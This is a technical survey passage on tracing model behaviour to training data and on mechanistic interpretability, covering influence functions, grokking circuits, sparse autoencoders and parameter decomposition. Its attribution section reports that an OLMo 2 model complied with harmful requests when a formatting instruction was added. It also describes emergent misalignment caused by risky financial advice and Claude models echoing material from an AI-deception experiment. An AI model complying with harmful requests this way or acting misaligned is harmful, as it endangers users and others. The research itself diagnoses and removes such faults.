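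Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays fixed throughout training in infinitely wide networks with a suitable scaling, the "lazy" regime described earlier. In networks whose hidden units adapt to the data, the kernel changes as those units change.

### The path kernel

A kernel machine is an older kind of model that compares a new input with stored training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

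Training sets the numbers aᵢ and b, which are then the same for every input. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that deep networks have this form too. Adding up the identity over the whole of training gives

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where y₀ is the untrained model's output and Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of Kₜ over training, then multiplies and divides each term by it. The result looks like a kernel machine in which b is y₀(x) and aᵢ is minus an average of ℓᵢ′. The average gives more weight to the times when the kernel between x and example i was largest.

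Domingos concluded that a network's weights are effectively a superposition of its training examples. On this view, deep learning relies on predefined features, whereas most researchers think it discovers new representations of the data.

However, aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. If the coefficients can vary with the input, a formula of this form can represent any function, even with a single training example, as long as that example's similarity to x is never zero. Knowing that a model can be written this way therefore tells us almost nothing about it. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) also describes it as an open question whether models of this form are a broader class than kernel machines. The conclusion about representations doesn't follow either, because the kernel depends on the weights at each moment, and training can change it by changing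 the network's internal features.

The integral still correctly divides a change in output among training examples if the steps are infinitely small. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes that condition. It treats each finite step as a straight line between two settings of the weights and averages the gradient of the output for x along the line. The inner product of this average with the step is exactly the change in output. The training gradients that produced the step stay fixed along the line, so the change divides exactly among the examples used in that step.

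The path kernel compares inputs along the path the weights took during training, whereas the loss kernel described earlier compares them by perturbing the weights of a single checkpoint.

### Dividing credit under AdamW

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the exact formula to AdamW. Adam moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so an example keeps affecting the weights for some steps after its minibatch, and the formula includes its contribution to each of those steps. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, has a separate term because no example causes it.

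An inner product is a sum over weights, so each example's contribution splits into one number for every weight at every step. Researchers can add these numbers up by layer, by stage of training or by group of examples. Storing them all is rarely possible, because a model with a million weights, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, would have 10 trillion numbers for one output on one input.

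The team tested the formula on two small image classifiers and a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. When they estimated the average gradient from 100 points along each training step, the summed contributions gave the same answer as the real model every time. With 10 points, the answers for the transformer matched only 74.8 per cent of the time.

This transformer showed grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. By about step 800 it fitted nearly all the training data, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero. It reached 100 per cent on new sums at step 1,939. According to the scores, the output layer contributed most during memorisation, the middle layers next learned a representation of the numbers, and the input and output layers then adjusted to fit that representation.

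To test this account, the team copied the trained attention layer and the first MLP layer into a network that was otherwise random. This network learned to get new sums right within 200 steps of training, without memorising first. Even if the scores are wrong, this is good evidence that the middle layers contained the reusable part of the solution.

Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They took 37 public checkpoints, made one simulated update from each, and divided up the resulting change in loss on unseen text. The contributions matched the real change to within about 0.01 per cent on average. Until around step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the MLP layers, and after that the attention layers contributed more. These results rest on only 37 simulated steps, which are a sparse sample of the training run.

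Even when the training examples' contributions add up exactly to the model's output, they may not predict what the output would be without one of the examples. Suppose the linear model's training set contains the input (1, 2) with target 5 twice, and the weights start at zero. The formula attributes 2.5 of the final output of 5 to each copy. But if you delete one copy and train to zero loss again, the output is still 5.

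Eichin and colleagues say they did not design their framework to give causal explanations. They used its scores to predict how removing training data would affect small image classifiers. The scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, two older attribution methods, but none of the methods did well.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Statisticians developed them for simpler models, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

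Suppose training has found the weights w\* with the lowest total loss, and example i then gets a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of L + εℓᵢ is zero. If the weights move by Δw, the gradient of L changes from zero to about HΔw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. So HΔw + ε∇ℓᵢ ≈ 0, which gives

Δw ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The change in the output for x is the inner product of Δw and ∇y(x). This resembles the identity above, but H⁻¹ shrinks the effect in directions where moving the weights would steeply raise the loss over the whole training set. Setting ε to −1 estimates the effect of removing the example.

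Suppose the model f(x) = wx has ten training examples, all with input 1. Nine have a target of 2 and one has a target of 12. The squared loss is lowest at the mean, w = 3. At this value, the loss on the example with target 12 has a slope of 2 × (3 − 12) = −18, and the total loss has a curvature of 2 × 10 = 20. The formula predicts that removing that example will change w by −18/20 = −0.9, to 2.1. Retraining without it gives w = 2. With 999 ordinary examples instead of nine, the predicted change is −0.00999 and the actual change is −0.01.

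The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, so nobody can compute or invert it in full. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvatures from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 16 million each. This let the team estimate influences in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

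Anthropic studied how language models generalise by examining which training passages most influenced them. It reasoned that a model that answered by splicing together pieces of its training text should be influenced most by passages that express nearly the same thought. If the most influential passages shared only a theme, the model had probably learned something more abstract. The larger models showed more of these abstract links. But a passage's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order to the test text.

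### Why influence estimates often fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that retraining would reach a minimum nearby. Training for deep networks usually stops before reaching any minimum, and these networks have many solutions. The loss may also be completely flat in some directions, as it is along the line of solutions in the linear model with the single example (1, 2). H then has no inverse. Programmers add a small constant to the curvatures so that H can be inverted, but the answer then depends on the constant.

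In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions in neural networks estimate something closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished weights than to the effect of retraining from scratch. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the training data.

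The direct way to check whether particular training examples caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them, which takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its attributions this way.

The top-ranked examples can also be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared different versions of influence functions and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. For instance, if a researcher asks why a model got a sentence's grammar right, a training example might rank highly because it shares the sentence's vocabulary. The results varied with the property, model size and the version used.

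Kowal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that attribution scores based on single test examples can favour similar wording over similar meaning. As a possible remedy, they look for training examples that influence an interpretable structure inside the model, such as a direction in its activations that represents a concept. They also show that some much simpler methods, including linear probes (classifiers that predict a property from the activations), approximate this calculation. These methods run more than 20 times faster than gradient-based ones and perform comparably when the training and test material are closely matched.

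### Differentiating through a whole training run

Another approach avoids the Hessian by treating all of training as one long calculation and applying the chain rule to it. The one-weight example from the start, with input 2, target 6 and a learning rate of 0.05, shows how. Let c be the example's weight in the loss, normally 1. The first step takes w from 1 to 1 + 0.8c, so the slope of w with respect to c is 0.8. The second step multiplies that slope by 0.6, because each step removes 40 per cent of any remaining difference, and adds 0.48 for c's direct effect on that step. The slope after two steps is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.48 = 0.96.

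*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for networks with millions or billions of weights by working backwards from the final output through every training step. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the training examples. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the program saves a few and recomputes the others.

To test the predictions, they removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same starting weights and data order. They then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on test examples, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Google's language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods (TRAK and EK-FAC) did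 no better than guessing.

This is far better evidence than a list of plausible-looking examples, but it covers only small, random changes to the data. The predictions get worse as more data are removed, because a straight-line estimate is reliable only near the original dataset. For both language models that Ilyas and Engstrom tested, the method scored only the fine-tuning examples, not the pre-training examples.

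Because the seed is fixed, the method predicts how one particular model would have differed with other training data, not how a model trained from another seed would behave. The BERT copies showed that models trained from different seeds can behave very differently, so a researcher studying the training procedure in general has to average the predictions over several seeds.

The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a proportionally larger effect. Ordinary training often isn't smooth enough, so *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which developed the underlying algorithm for models with up to 2 billion parameters, modifies the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler fix: train for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what comes after, which gives no credit to the examples used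 in those early steps.

Explaining each output requires a separate backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by running each pass on a weighted combination of outputs and estimating the separate results. They tested the method on 500 outputs each from an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a fine-tuned language model with 92 million. For the version that predicted the effects of retraining best, the table gives the rank correlation between its predictions and the results from 300 models, each retrained without 1 per cent of the data.

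| Backward passes for 500 outputs | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These shortcuts beat the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tried using the same computing resources, but they lose about half of the agreement with retraining. Even the exact method's correlation for the image classifier fell to 0.78 when 5 per cent of the data was missing.

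### Attribution on released language models

Researchers have started to use attribution to explain unwanted behaviour in released models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a fault in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model refused certain harmful requests after fine-tuning on demonstrations. It then went through preference training, which makes the accepted reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, and afterwards it complied with those requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

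The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the complying replies and the refusals. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected replies matched the direction of that average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted reply typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Similar activations don't prove that these pairs caused the fault, so the team changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful replies by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the highest-ranked pairs reduced them by 78 per cent, which suggests that many of the original labels were reversed. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful replies by 84 per cent.

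Once the probe was built, ranking the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when only a small number of pairs were removed.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) had much less success with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on 25,000 examples and looked for the sources of seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

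Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the training examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing the 10 per cent of examples ranked most responsible for the phrase "your feelings are valid" did not make the model say it less often. Deleting all the bold markup from the training data did not reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

The methods themselves had some use. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

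| How they chose what to remove | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC, which takes the most compute of these methods, was only slightly better than random removal. The judge did best, probably because a reader can easily recognise bad financial advice.

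### Many small effects and effects of groups

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why most of the habits survived. Fine-tuning may teach a habit through tiny effects spread over all the data. Alternatively, the model may have learned an assistant character before fine-tuning, so that almost any example of an assistant at work brings out the whole character, including its habits. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, it still presented both sides and leaned liberal, which fits either explanation. They used a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the network, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

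If many training examples have small, equal effects on a habit, even an attribution method that scores every example correctly cannot identify a small subset whose removal would eliminate the habit. Suppose each of 25,000 examples raises the log-odds of the habit by 0.0002, taking it from −3 to 2, or from about 5 per cent of answers to 88 per cent. Removing any 2,500 of them lowers the log-odds only to 1.5, which leaves the habit in 82 per cent of answers.

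Training examples can also be redundant. When the linear model's training set contained two copies of the same example, removing either had no effect, but removing both would have left the weights at zero and the output at 0 instead of 5. Influence functions also assign each copy zero influence, because once the model fits both copies perfectly, the gradient of each copy's loss is zero.

Differentiating through training has the same limitation, because a slope measures the effect of a tiny change. In the one-weight example, the slope with respect to c falls from 0.96 after two steps to about 0.001 after twenty, so by then slightly lowering the weight on the training example would hardly change the result. Yet removing the training example altogether would leave w at 1 instead of almost 3, which is about 2,000 times the change estimated from the slope.

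In such cases, attributing behaviour to a whole group of examples makes more sense. Anthropic did this informally in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When given prompts in a certain format, some earlier Claude models had referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on AI deception. Anthropic believes this happened because it had trained the models on many transcripts released with the experiment. The system card does not mention retraining any model without the transcripts, and none of the methods it lists for its case studies scores individual training examples.

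To test a group of training examples by retraining, researchers must first choose which examples to include. Even 100 examples can form more than 10³⁰ different groups, so researchers rely on clues such as a shared source. Goodfire grouped examples by source to find the four models whose replies did the most harm.

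## Recovering a network's computation from its weights and activations

To explain how a trained model produces a behaviour, researchers have to work from its weights and activations, because tracing the behaviour to training data can explain only why the model acquired it. In a few small networks, they have recovered the whole algorithm.

### Addition on a circle

One such network adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Like the transformer that Eichin and colleagues later trained on the same task, it showed grokking, in that it soon fitted all its training sums but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right.

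The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size, but it learned to place the numbers around a circle, like a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. That is the right answer, because 50 + 80 is 130, or 113 + 17. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the network needs no extra step to subtract 113.

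The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it can't simply add the angles. It uses two identities from school trigonometry instead:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Consecutive numbers are next to each other on the circle when k = 1, as in the example above, and 14 positions apart when k = 14.

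The first weight matrix turns a and b into sines and cosines. The attention and MLP layers combine these to get the sine and cosine of the sum. The last weights then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from two wrong answers, which would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

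### Testing the explanation by ablation

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The same waves appeared throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

A pattern in the weights might play no part in producing the answer, so the team tested the explanation by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts the explanation leaves out slightly hurt the network's performance.

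According to the explanation, the last weights should read only ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When the team removed those ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Giving every answer the same probability would have given a lower loss, 4.73.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same method of addition in an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum. But modular addition doesn't require this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work in which networks without attention learned the task by an algorithm that doesn't use these identities.

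### How the circuit formed before accuracy jumped

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the five frequencies the final network uses, so it falls as the circuit starts to work. The excluded loss is the training loss with only those five removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for sums it had memorised.

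For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training sums and the circuit contributed nothing. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Only then did the test loss drop suddenly, as the network lost its memorised answers. The circuit therefore formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy.

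AdamW's weight decay seems to cause grokking. The circuit can fit the training sums with smaller weights than memorising them requires, so weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, favours the circuit. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) derived a further prediction from this account. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the weights a general method needs stay the same size. With few enough examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general method. When the researchers took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed.

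Researchers can explain how this network computes its output and much of why training produced that computation, but not why it ended up with these five frequencies. Because 113 is prime, renumbering the symbols can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task, so the loss doesn't favor 14 over 15. The particular frequencies must come from the random starting weights and the random selection of training sums.

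The two measures also depend on knowing the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used them to foresee the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### Why larger models are harder to read

The modular-addition network was unusually easy to study because it did one task, the relevant mathematics was already known, and the team could run it on every possible input. Studying it still took a lot of manual work. A language model does many tasks with many circuits, and nobody can list all its inputs.

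Individual neurons in larger models also often seem to have several unrelated roles. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls such neurons polysemantic. It defines a feature as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron, so one neuron can take part in several features.

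According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks have more useful features to represent than they have neurons. A network can store these features as overlapping directions if few of them are active at once.

Three features can share two neurons in this way. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The inner products with the three feature directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the features' actual strengths.

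If the first two features are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both active features appear at half strength. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, this error affects only about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that used each neuron for one feature would have no such errors, but it would not represent the third feature at all.

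Someone examining the neurons one at a time would find that the first responds to all three features and the second to two. The number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle hold far more features than it has neurons.

Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) thinks language models compress features this way in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in their MLP neurons. Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*) argues that superposition is not the explanation for polysemantic neurons in an early image classifier. The next section discusses this argument.

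### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to do this. Its input is a list of activations x from one place in the model. It first calculates a strength for each entry in a large dictionary of features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild the input by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

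x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the input and the rebuilt copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Programmers usually fix the length of each direction dᵢ, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions drop this term and keep only the strongest few features for each input.

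The three overlapping features show what the penalty does. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the activations (1, 0) equal both d₁ and 1.5 d₁ + 0.5 d₂ + 0.5 d₃. The first description has a total strength of 1 and the second has a total strength of 2.5, so the penalty favours the first, which is the correct one here.

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to describe what they have in common. They can also change a feature's strength and see how the model's behaviour changes, as Wang and colleagues did with the persona features in GPT-4o. These methods help with the question of mechanism by showing what information a model represents at some point, but they don't show how the weights compute it. A study of development would have to follow the features through training.

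### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, partly because the penalty shrinks the estimated feature strengths. If the true strength of a single active feature is 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate of that strength. The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9.

These errors can make the model much worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. Replacing the real activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's output raised GPT-4's loss to the level it had reached after only 10 per cent of its pre-training compute. The features therefore missed some of what the model had learned over the rest of pre-training.

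The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Suppose that in the example above the first feature means "French" and the second means "cooking". Rebuilding the activations for a French recipe, (0.5, 0.87), takes both features, with a total strength of 2. A fourth dictionary entry for "French cooking", pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87), can rebuild the same activations with a total strength of 1. The loss is therefore lower when the combination has its own entry, even though the model has only three features.

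In practice, too, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. According to Goodfire, features become finer as autoencoders grow, without settling on a single true set. A dictionary can therefore be useful for finding information in a model, but we can't use its size to determine how many features the model has. Autoencoders can even find features in networks with random weights, so later work on testing explanations uses such networks as controls.

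### From features to circuits

To see how one feature produces another, researchers have to trace the first feature's effect through the layers in between. This is difficult in MLP layers because a typical feature is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes an MLP layer's input and is trained to match the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active features in place of thousands of neurons.

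This makes the links between features easy to calculate. If feature A has strength f and writes in direction d, and a later feature B reads in direction e, then A adds f × (d·e) to the sum that determines B's strength. For example, if f is 2 and d·e is 0.4, A adds 0.8.

Overlapping features have nonzero inner products even if they are unrelated, like the −0.5 between any two of the three directions above, so the values of d·e for every pair of features can't simply be read as the model's wiring diagram. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as links of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of linked features were never active together in millions of tokens.

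Attribution graphs avoid most of these false links by including only the features that are active on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) replaced a language model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and all later ones. It kept the attention patterns and the scaling factors between layers fixed at their values from the original run, so the effect of each feature on the next is a product like the one above. The graph links the words of the prompt, the active features and the output, with a number on each link.

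### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have learned to associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

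In the graph, features for Dallas activated a group of features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. A weaker link also ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

The transcoder only approximates the model, so the team treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had used only the direct association, this change should not have made it name the capital of California, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

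This is strong evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step for this prompt. The graph doesn't explain why training produced that step, and it may not apply to other prompts. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to fill this gap in GPT-2 with additional transcoders for the parts of each attention head, using about 10 to 20 features per token to rebuild the attention patterns.

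Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Splitting the weights

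Autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activations, but training changes the weights, and the model uses those weights on every input. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts, each with its own role.

We can write a weight matrix as a sum of parts in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, is the sum of a part that keeps only the first number and a part that keeps only the second. It is also the sum of a part that replaces both numbers with their average and a part that replaces each number with its difference from the average.

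The two splits differ in how many parts they use for each input. For the input (1, 0), the first split uses only one part, because the other outputs zero. The second split uses both, because one outputs (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0.5, −0.5). The first split is a simpler account of the network if its inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the second is simpler if they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The method therefore has to use the inputs as well as the weights to choose between the splits.

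Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction v and writes in a single direction u:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs all of it). This importance can depend on context. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), an earlier study, gives the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. The second "bank" probably matters more than the first for predicting what follows "manager".

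The loss has five terms. Two penalise any change in the model's output probabilities when the program reduces the unimportant subcomponents, one using random amounts and the other using amounts chosen to do the most damage. Another two favour giving each token few important subcomponents and making each subcomponent important for few tokens. The last term keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original weights.

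The method has to try different combinations of removals because two subcomponents might cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would class both as unnecessary. Removing only one would change the output by 5. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used random removals, which may miss the most damaging combinations. The newer method searches for those by gradient ascent, which follows the gradient in the direction that increases the loss.

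### Results from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token.

Many subcomponents had roles that a person could describe, and some accounted for attention patterns across several heads. For example, two subcomponents together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Researchers also edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

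| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of pre-training compute needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents judged important for each token therefore account for most of what the model does but miss much of what it learned late in training. The worst-case test, which searches for damaging removals, is harder. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output probabilities and the new ones was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

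Parameter decomposition aims to explain how a network computes its outputs on every input, rather than on one prompt. It doesn't explain how the subcomponents it finds arose, though researchers could apply it to checkpoints from different stages of training.

### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues suggested in their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that their method was more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found otherwise in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They split one matrix into components in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. They then gave a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick out the fifth. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 22 per cent with components from Bushnaq and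 colleagues' method and 57 per cent with components from a new method.

The new method ties each component to a feature from a sparse autoencoder, so the component is active only when the feature is. It also trains the components to reproduce their original matrix's output, instead of relying on the whole model's output many layers later. To test the components, the team edited Qwen-3-8B's weights to delete the ones most responsible for a chosen feature. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted components at random, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

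Cao and colleagues also split all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's layers into components, which they used to study a known circuit. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the circuit helps the model answer "Mary". One attention head in layer 8 attends to the name that appears twice, which helps later heads avoid it. When they deleted one pair of components from the weights, that head largely stopped attending to the repeated name.

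This progress in scale came with a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the model still work when any combination of inactive components is removed, because it had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Their components are easier to interpret and edit, but nobody has shown that the model meets this requirement with them.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model appears to be the largest in which anyone had completed a decomposition by late 2026, and that work covered only single matrices. The blog post *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) describes a run on ten matrices of a 13-billion-parameter model, but the author stopped it after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps because of the cost.

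### Tools with losses of their own

Most of these tools are themselves models trained by gradient descent on a loss that researchers chose. The study of modular addition instead relied on Fourier transforms and simple curve-fitting. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that few current tools use neurons, and most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations.

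| Tool | What its output should match | What else the loss penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations it receives | Active features |
| Transcoder | The output of an MLP layer | Active features |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition | The whole model's output, with parts removed | Important subcomponents, and weights left over |
| Cao and colleagues' decomposition | The output of one weight matrix, and the activations behind its features | Active components |

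These tools are themselves trained models, so they have the same problems as other trained models. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a tool has found the parts the network uses, since different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. The loss is also only a substitute for what researchers want, a correct and understandable account, and none of these losses measures whether a person can understand the result.

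Which tool looks best can depend on the loss. With the usual training objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition reproduced the small model's behaviour better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. When the team trained and tested the tools on a range of matching objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, although the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they were trained for.

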